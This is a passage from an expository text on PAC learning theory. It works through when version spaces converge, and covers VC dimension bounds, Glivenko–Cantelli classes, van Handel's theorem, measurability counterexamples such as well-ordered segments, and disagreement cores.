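This holds at any one sample size. To follow a whole run, it is enough to apply it at the sizes 2, 4, 8 and so on, because r_n cannot increase between them. Allow the bound at size 2^k to fail with probability δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to δ over all k ≥ 1. If n lies between 2^k and 2^(k+1), then r_n is at most the worst surviving error at 2^k, and 2^k is more than n/2. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n ≥ max(d, 2) simultaneously,

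r_n ≤ (4/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2k(k + 1)/δ)), where k is log₂ n rounded down.

Now let δ run through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With probability 1, the run satisfies the bound for at least one of these values, and the resulting term log₂(1/δ) does not grow with n. As k is at most log₂ n, there is a constant C (12 will do) such that, with probability 1,

r_n ≤ C (d ln(n/d) + ln ln n)/n for all sufficiently large n.

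The constant is the same for every class, distribution and target, but the sample size from which the bound holds varies from run to run. The ln ln n term appears because the bound covers all sample sizes at once. Giving each n its own share of the failure probability would have added a multiple of ln n instead, which for small d is as large as the main term. For any fixed class, ln ln n soon becomes negligible compared with d ln(n/d).

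Thresholds again do better than the general result, since the upper envelope of n·r_n grows like ln ln n, without the d ln(n/d) term. At a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound that holds for all n at once gives 0.000145, more than a hundred times the median of r_n.

### Infinite VC dimension

If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution. For any m, H shatters some set of 2m points. Let P be uniform on that set. After m examples, at least m of the points have not appeared. Since H shatters the set, some hypothesis in H agrees with the target on the points that have appeared and disagrees with it on all the others. This hypothesis is in the version space and has error at least 1/2, so r_m ≥ 1/2 for every sample and every target.

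Choosing more cleverly among the surviving hypotheses does not help. If the target is random, with every labelling of the 2m points equally likely, any prediction at an unseen point is wrong with probability 1/2. The learner's expected error after m examples is then at least 1/4, so it must be at least 1/4 for some particular target. From this and the upper bound, Blumer and colleagues conclude that a class is learnable with one sample size for all distributions and targets exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

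In this argument, however, the distribution depends on m. For m = 100, it is uniform on 200 points, and r_100 is at least 1/2. After 2,000 examples from the same distribution, the probability that at least one point is still unseen is below 1%, and r_n is 0 once all the points have appeared.

Version spaces can converge to the target under every distribution even when the class has infinite VC dimension. Let H consist of all subsets of the natural numbers. The worst surviving hypothesis mislabels every number not yet seen, so its error r_n is the total probability of the unseen numbers. For any η > 0, some finite set of numbers has probability at least 1 − η, and with probability 1 every number in that set with positive probability eventually appears in the sample. Hence r_n tends to 0 almost surely, but no rate holds for all distributions.

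The class of finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, and its surviving hypotheses need not approach the target. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let the target label every point there 1. After any number of examples, a union of tiny intervals around the sampled points is consistent but has error close to 1. Blumer and colleagues show that a learner can still succeed on this class by choosing a consistent union of few intervals, with a sample size that depends on how many intervals the target has.

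### When no hypothesis fits

The proof for finite VC dimension never used the assumption that c lies in H. Suppose the assumption is false and every hypothesis has error at least ε₀ > 0. Any survivor then has error above ε for every ε below ε₀, so the bound on Pr(r_n > ε) also limits the probability that anything survives. Letting ε approach ε₀,

Pr(V_n is not empty) ≤ 2 Π_H(2n) 2^(−ε₀n/2).

For a class of finite VC dimension and any fixed ε > 0, the probability that some hypothesis with error above ε is consistent with m independent random examples labelled by the target tends to 0 as m grows. A hypothesis that has been ruled out stays ruled out, so with probability 1 all hypotheses with error above ε are ruled out after finitely many examples.

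For example, suppose a learner uses thresholds under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], but the target labels only the points between 0.3 and 0.6 as 1. The best threshold labels everything 0 and has error 0.3. A threshold cannot label a point 1 and a higher point 0, so the version space becomes empty once the sample contains one point from the interval and one above it. The probability that this has not happened after n examples is 0.7^n + 0.6^n − 0.3^n, which is 3.4% for n = 10. The general bound falls below 5% only at 85 examples.

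Noisy labels have the same effect. If each label is independently wrong with probability 0.1, every hypothesis disagrees with at least a tenth of new labels on average. The double-sample argument applies unchanged if we treat each pair of an instance and its label as a single point.

For VC classes with noiseless labels, the version space eventually becomes empty unless H contains hypotheses with error arbitrarily close to 0. However, a hypothesis with small error can take many examples to eliminate. One with error 0.001 survives a thousand examples with probability 37%.

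Without finite VC dimension, the version space may never become empty, even when the target is not in H. In the earlier example, H was the finite subsets of [0, 1] under the uniform distribution, together with the all-ones target. If we remove the target from H, every remaining hypothesis has error 1, yet {x_1, …, x_n} always fits the sample.

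## Which classes converge almost surely, and which do not?

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for convergence under every distribution, but it is not necessary. The class of all subsets of the natural numbers has infinite VC dimension and still converges, as does every other class on the natural numbers. For any such class, r_n is at most the total probability of the numbers not yet seen, which goes to zero almost surely under every distribution.

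For the class of all subsets, r_n equals the total probability of the numbers not yet seen, and how fast it shrinks depends on the tail of P. A number with probability p_k has probability (1 − p_k)^n of not appearing in n examples, so the mean of r_n is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^n over all k. If p_k = 2^(−k), the mean is about 1.44/n, close to the 1.5/n for thresholds. If p_k is proportional to 1/k², the mean is about 0.69/√n. If the numbers above k together have probability 1/log₂(k + 2), the mean is still about 7% after a million examples and 4.5% after a billion.

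No rule for choosing among the hypotheses consistent with the sample can remove this dependence on P. Bousquet and colleagues prove that for this class, given any learner and any rate that tends to 0, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the learner's expected error is at least on the order of that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

The same argument works on any instance space if P puts all its weight on countably many points. So a version space can fail to converge only if P has a continuous part, as the uniform distribution on [0, 1] does.

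### The Glivenko–Cantelli property

By the law of large numbers, the share of the sample that falls in a fixed set A converges to P(A) with probability 1. H is a Glivenko–Cantelli class for P if the largest gap between sample share and probability, over all sets in H, tends to 0 almost surely. A universal Glivenko–Cantelli class has this property for every P, though the speed of convergence may depend on P. In a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class, one speed works for all P. Hanneke and Xu (2025) note in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that, under weak measurability conditions, the uniform property is equivalent to finite VC dimension. Without such conditions, finite VC dimension does not guarantee even the universal property.

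If the error regions h Δ c form a Glivenko–Cantelli class for P, the version space converges almost surely. In such a class, the largest gap between a region's share of the sample and its probability tends to 0 almost surely. A surviving hypothesis's error region contains no sample points, so its probability is at most this gap, and therefore so is r_n. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes such guarantees as "what you see is what you get", meaning that each hypothesis's error on the sample is close to its error on new data.

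It remains to get from H to its error regions. A criterion that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971 does this for one fixed P. Let N_n be the number of different labellings that H gives to x_1, …, x_n. Under suitable measurability conditions, H is a Glivenko–Cantelli class for P exactly when

E[ln N_n]/n → 0.

The error regions pick out exactly as many subsets of the sample as H has labellings of it, so they meet the criterion whenever H does. Therefore, if H is a Glivenko–Cantelli class for P, its version spaces converge under P for every target.

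If H has finite VC dimension d, ln N_n is at most d ln(en/d), so the criterion holds for every P. For the class of all subsets of the natural numbers, N_n = 2^k, where k is the number of distinct values in the sample. The chance that the next example is a new value tends to 0, so k grows more slowly than n and the criterion holds. For the class of finite subsets of [0, 1] under the uniform distribution, the sampled points are all distinct, so N_n = 2^n, the ratio (ln N_n)/n stays at ln 2, and the criterion fails.

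### Van Handel's theorem

To show that a class has the universal property, one would have to check the criterion for every P. Van Handel (2010), in *The Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Property*, gives equivalent conditions that involve no sampling. The theorem covers bounded functions in general, of which concepts are a special case, and makes two assumptions:

- The instance space is standard: its measurable sets have the same structure as those of some complete metric space with a countable dense subset. The real line, Euclidean spaces and countable sets all qualify.
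- The class is separable: it has a countable subfamily such that, for every h in H and every finite set of points, some member of the subfamily agrees with h on those points. Thresholds are separable, because the rational thresholds are such a subfamily. The finite subsets of [0, 1] are not. Countably many finite sets cover only countably many points, so for any other point x, none of them agrees with {x} at x.

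Under these assumptions, the following are equivalent:

1. H is a universal Glivenko–Cantelli class.
2. H has finite bracketing numbers for every P. An ε-bracket is a pair of measurable sets A ⊆ B with P(B \ A) ≤ ε, and it covers every hypothesis that contains A and lies inside B. The bracketing number is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together cover H, and it must be finite for every ε > 0.
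3. H is totally bounded in L1(P) for every P. This means that for every ε > 0 there are finitely many concepts such that every h in H differs from one of them on a set of probability at most ε.
4. H contains no Boolean σ-independent sequence. A sequence of sets A_1, A_2, … is Boolean σ-independent if every infinite pattern of membership occurs: for any set F of indices, some point lies in A_j for each j in F and in no other A_j.

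The class of all subsets of the natural numbers satisfies the second condition. Choose m so that the numbers above m have probability at most ε. For each subset S of {1, …, m}, let A be S and let B be S together with all the numbers above m. These 2^m brackets cover the class. The fourth condition holds because there are uncountably many infinite patterns, and each needs a different point.

Finite bracketing numbers imply convergence by a simplified form of what van Handel calls the usual Blum–DeHardt argument. Fix a target c and a finite set of ε-brackets that covers H. Every hypothesis in a bracket (A, B) labels the points of A with 1 and the points outside B with 0. If A \ c or c \ B has positive probability, an example eventually lands there and eliminates the whole bracket. There are finitely many brackets, so after finitely many examples the only ones left are those for which both sets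 have probability 0. In these brackets, every hypothesis lies between A and B, and c does too, up to probability 0. Each hypothesis's error is then at most the probability of B \ A, which is at most ε. Therefore, with probability 1, r_n ≤ ε from some point on.

The argument needs finite bracketing numbers only for the distribution that produces the data. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because they shatter any finite set of points on a circle, but they converge under the uniform distribution on a square. Divide the square into m² equal cells. The boundary of a convex set consists of at most four arcs, each of which only rises or only falls from left to right and so passes through fewer than 2m cells. Let A be the union of the cells inside the convex set, and B the union of the cells that meet it. Then P(B \ A) is at most 8/m, and there are only finitely many such pairs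 for each m, so the bracketing numbers are finite. Convergence fails under the uniform distribution on a circle when the target is the full disc. The polygon with its corners at the sampled points labels them all correctly and every other point of the circle incorrectly, so r_n = 1 for every n.

The proof from VC dimension is still needed because the brackets give no single sample size that works for every distribution. Van Handel constructs a countable class of subsets of the natural numbers that has VC dimension 2, but whose bracketing numbers can, for a suitable choice of P, grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks.

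The hardest step in van Handel's proof starts from a distribution with infinite bracketing numbers. There must then be a set of positive probability such that, for any finite list of its pieces with positive probability, a single hypothesis splits every piece into two parts of positive probability. Choosing hypotheses one after another, each splitting all the pieces left by the earlier ones, produces a sequence that realises every finite pattern. Because the space is assumed to be standard, the pieces can be shrunk to compact sets, which ensures that the infinite patterns occur too.

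A Boolean σ-independent sequence also prevents the version space from converging. Van Handel shows that for such a sequence, the sets A_1, A_2, … behave like independent coin tosses under some distribution. Suppose the coin is fair, and let A_1 be the target. Any other A_j agrees with A_1 at a random point with probability 1/2, and at all n sampled points with probability 2^(−n). Given the sample's labels, these events are independent for different j. Since the sequence is infinite, with probability 1 infinitely many sets remain in the version space for every n. Each has error 1/2, so r_n never falls below 1/2.

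For separable classes on standard spaces, the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. The largest error of any hypothesis in the version space tends to 0 for every distribution and every target in H exactly when the four conditions hold.

### The limit set

If r_n tends to 0, every hypothesis in the intersection of all the V_n has error 0, because its error is at most r_n for every n. If the target is in H and no other hypothesis in H has error 0, the intersection contains only the target.

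Any particular hypothesis of error 0 stays in the version space forever with probability 1, but uncountably many of them need not all stay. If the target is the empty set, P is uniform on [0, 1] and H also contains every single-point set, then each {x} has error 0. But the first example, x_1, eliminates {x_1}, and the whole sequence eliminates countably many such sets.

The converse is false, because the intersection can be the target alone even when r_n does not tend to 0. The finite sets with the all-ones target showed this for an uncountable, non-separable class, but it can also happen in a countable class. Let the target be the interval [0, 1], let P be uniform on it, and let the other hypotheses be all finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints and total length at most 1/2. Each wrong hypothesis has error at least 1/2, so it survives n examples with probability at most 2^(−n).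 Since there are only countably many wrong hypotheses, with probability 1 the examples eventually eliminate each of them, leaving only the target in the intersection. But at any given n, tiny rational intervals around the n sampled points form a wrong hypothesis that is still consistent. Its error can be arbitrarily close to 1, so r_n = 1 for every n. Similarly, the half-lines [1, ∞), [2, ∞), … have no point in common, although each is infinitely long.

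This class is countable and therefore separable, so it must contain a Boolean σ-independent sequence. One such sequence consists of the sets A_k of numbers whose 2k-th binary digit is 1. Each A_k is a finite union of rational intervals with total length 1/2. For any set of indices k, the number with 1 in the 2k-th binary place for each of those k and 0 in every other place lies in exactly the corresponding sets A_k.

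A learner can still find the target in this class by listing the hypotheses in a fixed order and always outputting the first one that fits the sample. If the target is k-th in the list, at most k − 1 hypotheses come before it, so the output has error above ε with probability at most (k − 1)(1 − ε)^n. This holds for every countable class and every distribution, but the bound depends on the target through k. Bousquet and colleagues credit Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai with a general form of this result, which states that a class can be learned with a sample size that depends on the target but not on the distribution exactly when the class is a countable union of VC classes.

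### Stationary data

The bracket argument uses independence only to ensure that every set of positive probability eventually receives an example. Van Handel extends the theorem to strictly stationary sequences, in which the joint distribution of any stretch of data depends on its length but not on where it begins. Under the same two assumptions, a class is universal Glivenko–Cantelli exactly when its sample shares converge uniformly for every stationary sequence. Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel had earlier proved uniform convergence for VC classes when the sequence is also ergodic, meaning that long-run frequencies do not vary from run to run.

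Without ergodicity, the limits are the long-run frequencies of the particular run. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether all the examples come from P_1 or P_2. If the toss selects P_1, the worst surviving error under P_1 tends to 0, but the surviving hypotheses may remain wrong on points that only P_2 produces.

Convergence can also be much slower when examples are dependent. Suppose each instance repeats the previous one with probability 0.999 and is otherwise a fresh draw. For thresholds under the uniform distribution, it then takes about 72,500 examples to bring r_n down to 0.05 with probability 95%, compared with 72 independent examples.

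For stationary data, separability matters even when the VC dimension is finite. Van Handel cites an example by Adams and Nobel, and the effect can be seen on a circle. Fix a rotation by an irrational fraction of a full turn. The orbit of a point is the set of all points reached from it by repeated rotation, forwards or backwards. Let H consist of the empty set, which is the target, and the complement of every orbit. This class has VC dimension 2. Each orbit is countable, so its complement has error 1 under the uniform distribution.

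If the examples are independent, the first two lie in different orbits with probability 1. The complement of an orbit fits the sample only if the orbit contains every example, so after two examples only the target remains in the version space. Suppose instead that the first example is uniform and each later one is a rotation of the one before it. This sequence is stationary and ergodic, and each example is still uniform. But all the examples lie in one orbit, so the complement of that orbit stays in the version space and r_n = 1 for every n.

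### Classes that are not separable

Outside van Handel's assumptions, a class can converge for every distribution and target without being Glivenko–Cantelli. Hanneke and Xu give the finite subsets of [0, 1] as an example. The set {x_1, …, x_n} contains the whole sample but has probability 0 under the uniform distribution, so the largest gap between a set's sample frequency and its probability is 1 for every n. Every concept consistent with the sample still has error 0 under that distribution, because it differs from the finite target at only finitely many points. If P puts positive probability on some individual points, a consistent concept's error comes only from those that have not yet appeared in the sample, and their total probability tends to 0.

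The Glivenko–Cantelli property limits how far a set's share of the sample can rise above or fall below its probability, but only the second limit matters for the version space. If an error region contains any sample points, the sample has already eliminated the hypothesis, so the only harmful error regions are those with a large probability and no sample points. When the target is finite, every error region is finite and has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so none are harmful. If we add the whole interval [0, 1] to the class and make it the target, the complement of {x_1, …, x_n} is a harmful error region for every n, which is why r_n stayed at 1 in the earlier example.

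The conditions in van Handel's theorem do not distinguish these two classes, although only the smaller one converges. With or without the whole interval, the class is totally bounded in L1(P) for every P and contains no Boolean σ-independent sequence, but it has infinite bracketing numbers under the uniform distribution and is not Glivenko–Cantelli.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents Vapnik and Chervonenkis's result that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent. Bousquet and colleagues likewise equate the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property with convergence of every ERM learner under every distribution. For realizable samples, the example of the finite sets shows that the property is not necessary for this convergence in general, although it is necessary for separable classes on standard spaces.

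A class can also be learnable when its version space does not converge to the target. *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures* (Pestov, 2011) considers the class of all finite subsets of a space and their complements. Suppose P is non-atomic, so no single point has positive probability. A learner that outputs the empty set or the whole space, whichever fits the first label, has error 0 after one example with probability 1. But a consistent learner that always outputs a finite set has error 1 on any target whose complement is finite, however many examples it sees.

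This learner succeeds because all finite sets are equivalent under a non-atomic distribution, since any two of them differ with probability 0. If the class contained only the empty set and the whole space, one representative of each group of equivalent sets, the version space would also converge after one example. *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* (2000) shows more generally that the choice of representatives can decide whether sample frequencies converge uniformly.

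Pestov gives a criterion for learnability with a single sample size that works for all non-atomic distributions. It replaces the points in the definition of shattering with uncountable sets. A class shatters uncountable sets A_1, …, A_k if, for every subcollection of them, some concept in the class contains the sets in the subcollection and is disjoint from the others. The largest such k is the VC dimension modulo countable sets. This dimension is 1 for the class of finite sets and their complements, because no concept in that class can contain one uncountable set and be disjoint from another.

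On standard spaces, the class is learnable in this sense exactly when the modified dimension is finite. Pestov's proof for general classes uses Martin's Axiom, an additional assumption of set theory that follows from the continuum hypothesis. The axiom is unnecessary if the class has a countable subfamily such that every concept is the pointwise limit of a sequence from it. In that case, learnability also implies that every consistent learner succeeds, so learnability and convergence coincide. The class of unions of rational intervals is countable, but it does not contradict this result, because the learner that works through a list needs a sample size that depends on the target.

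Hanneke and Xu left open whether there is a good characterization of the classes on which every consistent learner converges under every realizable distribution. For separable classes on standard spaces, the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property is such a characterization, by the coin-tossing argument above. A general characterization would have to distinguish the class of finite subsets of [0, 1] from that class with the set [0, 1] added. The 2025 sequel on learning without a perfect hypothesis assumes the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property for its target-dependent rates. No general answer appears to have been published since.

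## Can a class of VC dimension one fail to converge?

Yes, although such a class is unlikely to turn up in practice. The double-sample proof for finite VC dimension assumed that certain events have probabilities, including the event that some surviving hypothesis has error above ε. The samples on which a single hypothesis agrees with the target form a measurable set, and the event for the whole class is the union of these sets over every hypothesis with error above ε. A countable union of measurable sets is measurable, but an uncountable union need not be, and most hypothesis classes are uncountable. The course notes *Empirical processes* (2025) begin with the same problem for suprema over uncountable classes, and generalise convergence in probability and almost sure convergence to handle it.

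### Thresholds in a different order

Thresholds are nested, meaning that given any two, one labels 1 every point that the other labels 1. A nested class cannot shatter two points, because it cannot contain both a concept that labels only the first of them 1 and a concept that labels only the second 1. This argument does not depend on the usual order of the numbers. *Measurability Aspects of the Compactness Theorem for Sample Compression Schemes* (Kalajdzievski, 2012) proves that the initial segments of any total order on at least two points, together with the empty set, have VC dimension 1.

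In 1980, M. Durst and R. M. Dudley used a well-ordering of [0, 1], which is an order in which every non-empty set of points has an earliest member. In their order, each point also has only countably many points before it. The usual order by size has neither property, since the numbers above 0 have no smallest member and uncountably many numbers lie below 0.5.

If the continuum hypothesis holds, [0, 1] has a well-ordering in which every point has only countably many predecessors. The hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, is that every uncountable subset of [0, 1] has as many members as [0, 1] itself. By the axiom of choice, [0, 1] has some well-ordering. If no point in it has uncountably many predecessors, this is the desired order. Otherwise, take the earliest point with uncountably many predecessors, and let S be the set of those predecessors. Each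 member of S has only countably many predecessors, and by the hypothesis S has as many members as [0, 1]. Matching S one-to-one with [0, 1] therefore carries the order on S over to [0, 1].

Write x ≺ y if x comes before y in this order, and let I_y be the set of all points before y. Blumer and colleagues adapted the example to learning, and the version here is a mirror image of theirs. Let H consist of all the segments I_y and the whole interval, let P be uniform, and let the target be the whole interval, so that every example has label 1. Only countably many points equal or come before at least one of the n examples, so some point y comes after all of them, and I_y contains the whole sample. This segment stays in the version space, but it is countable, so it has probability 0 and error 1. Hence r_n = 1 for every n and every sample.

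The finite subsets of [0, 1] with the all-ones target failed in the same way, but that class shatters every finite set, whereas this one gives n points at most n + 1 labellings. Both failures depend on including the whole interval in the class. Durst and Dudley's original class contained only the segments. It is not a Glivenko–Cantelli class, since some segment of probability 0 always contains the sample, but its version spaces converge under every distribution because any two segments differ at only countably many points.

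### Where the proof breaks

In this example the event r_n > ε has a well-defined probability of 1, but the event J in the double-sample proof has no well-defined probability. J is the event that some error region contains no points of the first sample and at least εn/2 points of the second.

For n = 100 and ε = 0.5, J occurs when at least 25 points of the second sample come later in the well-ordering than the whole first sample, because the error region of I_z consists of z and everything after it. If we fix the first sample and draw the second, all 100 new points come later with probability 1, so J occurs. If we instead fix all 200 points and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members, J occurs only if the latest 25 points all end up in the second sample, which has probability at most 2^(−25), or about one in 33 million.

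Both calculations are correct. The proof uses the first to show that J is likely whenever a bad hypothesis survives, and the second to show that J is unlikely. For a measurable event the two would have to agree, by Fubini's theorem, which allows integration over the two samples in either order. So J has no probability. Bousquet and colleagues work out the case of one point in each sample. For fixed x, almost every y comes after x, while for fixed y, almost no x comes before it. The set of pairs with x ≺ y therefore has outer measure 1 and inner measure 0. (The outer measure of a set is the smallest probability of any measurable set that contains it, and the inner measure is the largest probability of any measurable set inside it.)

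### Martin's Axiom

The continuum hypothesis was needed only to make every segment measurable. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, observes that Martin's Axiom, a weaker assumption, is enough. Under this axiom, the union of a family of null sets (sets of probability 0) is also null if the family has fewer members than [0, 1] has points. One can well-order [0, 1] so that every segment has fewer points than the whole interval. Each point is null under the uniform distribution, so each segment is also null and therefore measurable. If the continuum hypothesis fails, some of these segments are uncountable yet smaller than [0, 1]. No Borel set (a set built from intervals by countable set operations) has such a size, so these segments are measurable but not Borel.

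Pestov also shows that the class is learnable, even though its version space does not converge. The learner lists the whole interval first, then the segments in order, and outputs the first concept in the list that fits the sample. If the target is the whole interval, the learner is always correct. If the target is a segment I_y, the output never comes later in the list than I_y. Under the continuum hypothesis, only countably many concepts come that early, so the double-sample proof is valid for them. The sample size is therefore the usual one for VC dimension 1, whatever the target.

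The same "first in, first served" rule yields a general theorem: under Martin's Axiom, a class of universally measurable sets on a standard space is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The rule exists only in principle because nobody can write down a well-ordering of [0, 1]. Other consistent learners may still fail. Pestov ended by asking whether the standard axioms alone are enough to prove that some consistent learner fails on some class of finite VC dimension.

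### A counterexample from the standard axioms

A class of VC dimension one can fail to converge. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (de Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues, 2026) replaces the countable segments with a growing chain of Borel null sets.

Let κ be the smallest number of null subsets of [0, 1] whose union is not null. It is uncountable and at most the number of points in [0, 1], but the standard axioms do not settle its value. Choose κ null sets A_α whose union is not null, indexed by the ordinals α below κ (ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity). Then build a chain of Borel null sets, choosing each C_α to contain A_α and every earlier set in the chain. This is possible because A_α and the earlier sets are fewer than κ null sets, so their union is null and lies in a Borel null set.

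The sets C_α increase, and their union Y contains every A_α, so Y has positive outer measure. Some Borel set G contains Y and has probability equal to the outer measure of Y. Let P be the uniform distribution on G. Under P, every C_α still has probability 0, while Y has outer measure 1.

The class consists of all the C_α, the empty set and [0, 1]. It is nested, so its VC dimension is 1. The learner outputs the empty set if the sample has no positive examples. If all the positive examples lie in Y, it outputs the first C_α that contains them, and otherwise it outputs [0, 1]. When the target is some C_β, the output is a subset of C_β, so the output contains no negative examples and the learner is consistent.

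Let the target be [0, 1]. If all n examples lie in Y, the learner outputs a null set and has error 1. If any example lies outside Y, only [0, 1] fits the sample, so the error is 0. The error of the worst survivor, r_n, is the same in both cases. De Arruda Campos and colleagues prove by induction that, for every n, the set of samples lying wholly in Y has outer probability 1. Their definition of learnability requires the outer probability of a bad sample to tend to 0, so the learner fails.

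Outer probability 1 is weaker than probability 1. Under the continuum hypothesis, the chain can be chosen to cover all of [0, 1], and then every sample is bad, as in the older example. In some models of set theory, however, κ null sets never cover a set of positive probability. Y then has inner measure 0, so the samples with r_n = 0 also have outer probability 1, and the event "r_n tends to 0" has no probability. The convergence theorem therefore fails in those models, even though the worst error is not sure to stay large.

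The theorem concerns one learner, and de Arruda Campos and colleagues note that another rule might still learn the class. Pestov's rule does so with no extra axiom. It lists [0, 1] first, then the empty set, then the C_α in order, and outputs the first concept that fits the sample.

- If the target is [0, 1] or the empty set, the output is exactly right after one example.
- If the target is C_β, the output comes no later in the list than C_β, and fewer than κ concepts come that early. For each of them with error above ε, consider the set of samples that it fits. Choose countably many of these sets whose union has the largest possible probability. Each of the others adds only a null set to that union, and fewer than κ null sets have a null union, which is true for samples of any size and any Borel distribution. The chance that the learner's error exceeds ε is therefore at most the chance that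 some member of a countable class of VC dimension at most 1 survives with error above ε. The usual guarantee covers that case.

So this class, like the older one, is learnable even though its version space can fail to converge. Pestov's theorem for all classes of finite VC dimension still assumes Martin's Axiom.

### Conditions that exclude such classes

Blumer and colleagues call a class well behaved if the two events in their double-sample proof are measurable for every Borel target, every distribution, every ε and every sample size. They credit this definition to Shai Ben-David. The proof requires exactly this condition, but it is awkward to check directly. Universal separability is easier to check, and Ben-David proved that it implies a class is well behaved. A class is universally separable if every hypothesis in it is the pointwise limit of a sequence from one countable subfamily.

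Suppose a hypothesis h with error above ε fits the sample, and let h_1, h_2, … be a sequence from the subfamily that converges to h at every point. Because the sample is finite, h_k agrees with h on all of it once k is large enough. The error of h_k also converges to the error of h, so some h_k fits the sample and has error above ε. The event r_n > ε is therefore a union over the countable subfamily, and the same argument works for J.

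The rational thresholds are such a subfamily for thresholds, and the rectangles with rational corners are one for rectangles. The well-ordered example has no such subfamily. Given any countable subfamily, some point z comes after the ends of all its segments, so none of them contains z. If w comes after z, then I_w contains z but not w. No member of the subfamily contains z but not w, even if the whole interval is included, because the whole interval contains both.

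Some proofs reach smaller sample sizes by taking a second sample longer than the first, which requires a slightly different measurability condition. Kalajdzievski proves that universally separable classes meet that condition as well. A class can also be well behaved without being universally separable. Blumer and colleagues point out that the class of all single-point subsets of [0, 1] is an example, since no countable subfamily approximates the rest.

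*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) weakens the requirement further. It requires only that the event that some hypothesis has an error rate at least ε/2 higher on the second sample than on the first be null-measurable. A null-measurable event differs from some Borel set only within a null set, so it has a well-defined probability even if it isn't Borel itself. The event r_n > ε needs no separate condition, because every first sample for which it occurs belongs to the set of first samples that give the two-sample event conditional probability above 1/2, and that set is measurable by Fubini's theorem.

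Gupta proves that every class with a jointly measurable parameterisation meets this condition. This means that each hypothesis is h_θ for some θ in a standard space, and that h_θ(x) is a measurable function of the pair (θ, x). The proof has three steps:

1. Consider all triples of a parameter and two samples in which h_θ has the required gap between its error rates. The gap is a finite sum of measurable functions, so these triples form a Borel set.
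2. The event itself is the projection of this set onto the two samples, which discards θ. Projections of Borel sets are not always Borel, but they belong to a slightly larger family, the analytic sets.
3. Analytic sets are null-measurable for every Borel distribution.

These facts are classical, and Dudley and David Pollard had already used them in conditions for whole classes. Gupta locates the weakest point at which the double-sample proof needs them and gives an example that separates null-measurable events from Borel ones. Let A be an analytic set of real numbers that is not Borel, and let H consist of the empty set and the single-point sets {a} with a in A. With the empty set as target, one point x in the first sample and one point y in the second, the event at ε = 1 is that y lies in A and differs from x. This event is null-measurable but not Borel. The theorem covers realizable samples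 with measurable targets on standard spaces, and Gupta checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. Whether the theorem extends to non-measurable targets is open.

Ordinary parametric classes meet the condition almost automatically. For half-planes, polynomials of fixed degree or neural networks of fixed size, the parameters are a finite list of real numbers, and the label is 1 when a continuous function of the parameters and input is at least 0. The set of pairs (θ, x) with label 1 is then closed, hence Borel. Combinations of such classes, such as using one hypothesis on a region and another elsewhere, also meet the condition if the choice of region is measurable in the same sense.

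Indexing a class by a real number does not by itself make the parameterisation jointly measurable. A single number y indexes each segment I_y, but the set of pairs with x ≺ y has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. The class made up of the finite subsets of [0, 1] and the whole interval does have a jointly measurable parameterisation, by lists of elements, so it fails to converge only because its VC dimension is infinite.

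## Do the surviving hypotheses come to agree at almost every point?

The surviving hypotheses do not always come to agree at almost every point, even for a class of VC dimension 1, as the single-point sets with an empty target showed earlier. The target is a survivor, and if two survivors differ at a point, one of them differs from the target there. The region of disagreement is therefore the union of the survivors' error regions. The worst surviving error r_n is the probability of the largest error region, while P(DIS(V_n)) is the probability of their union. Small error regions can together cover the whole instance space if they lie in different places.

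### Intervals with an empty target

Let H consist of the closed intervals inside [0, 1] and the empty set, let P be uniform, and let the target be the empty set. Every example then has label 0, so the version space consists of the empty set and every interval that contains no sample point. The error of an interval is its length, so r_n is the length of the longest of the n + 1 pieces into which the sample divides [0, 1]. This length is of order ln n / n, as with the uniform spacings earlier. Its mean is 0.051 for 100 examples, more than three times the figure for thresholds.

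But any point x outside the sample lies in some interval short enough to miss every sample point. That interval labels x 1, and the empty set labels it 0. So the region of disagreement is all of [0, 1] except the n sample points, and it has probability 1 for every n. The class has VC dimension 2, so r_n still tends to 0 at the guaranteed rate.

Thresholds behave differently because all their error regions have one end at the target θ, so those on the same side of θ overlap. The region of disagreement is the gap around θ, which has probability at most 2r_n.

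For an interval target of positive length w, the region of disagreement behaves at first as it does for the empty target, and later as it does for a threshold. Until an example falls inside the target, tiny intervals everywhere remain consistent with the sample, so the region has probability 1. After that, every surviving interval must contain the positive example, and the region soon consists of two gaps, one at each end of the target, with a total mean length of about 4/n. For w = 0.01, the first positive example takes 100 draws on average, and there is a 5% chance that the first 298 draws include none.

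### The disagreement core

The region's limit depends only on hypotheses very close to the target. Write B(c, r) for the set of hypotheses in H with error at most r. As r decreases, DIS(B(c, r)) can only lose points. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the disagreement core of c as the limit of these regions as r tends to 0, which is the set of points in all of them. For the threshold at θ, the core is the single point θ. For an interval [a, b] of positive length, it is {a, b}. For the empty target, it is all of [0, 1], because every point lies in arbitrarily short intervals.

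For a class of finite VC dimension, the region of disagreement converges to the core almost surely, in the sense that the set of points belonging to only one of the two has probability tending to 0. The proof has two parts:

- Once r_n ≤ r, every survivor is in B(c, r), so the region lies inside DIS(B(c, r)). Since r_n tends to 0, this holds eventually for every r > 0, and the probability of DIS(B(c, r)) tends to that of the core as r shrinks.
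- Fix a point x in the core. There are hypotheses with error as small as we like that mislabel x. One with error δ survives n examples with probability at least 1 − nδ, so the chance that none of them survives is 0. With probability 1, x is therefore still in the region after n examples. Averaging over x shows that the sample almost surely removes at most a set of probability 0 from the core.

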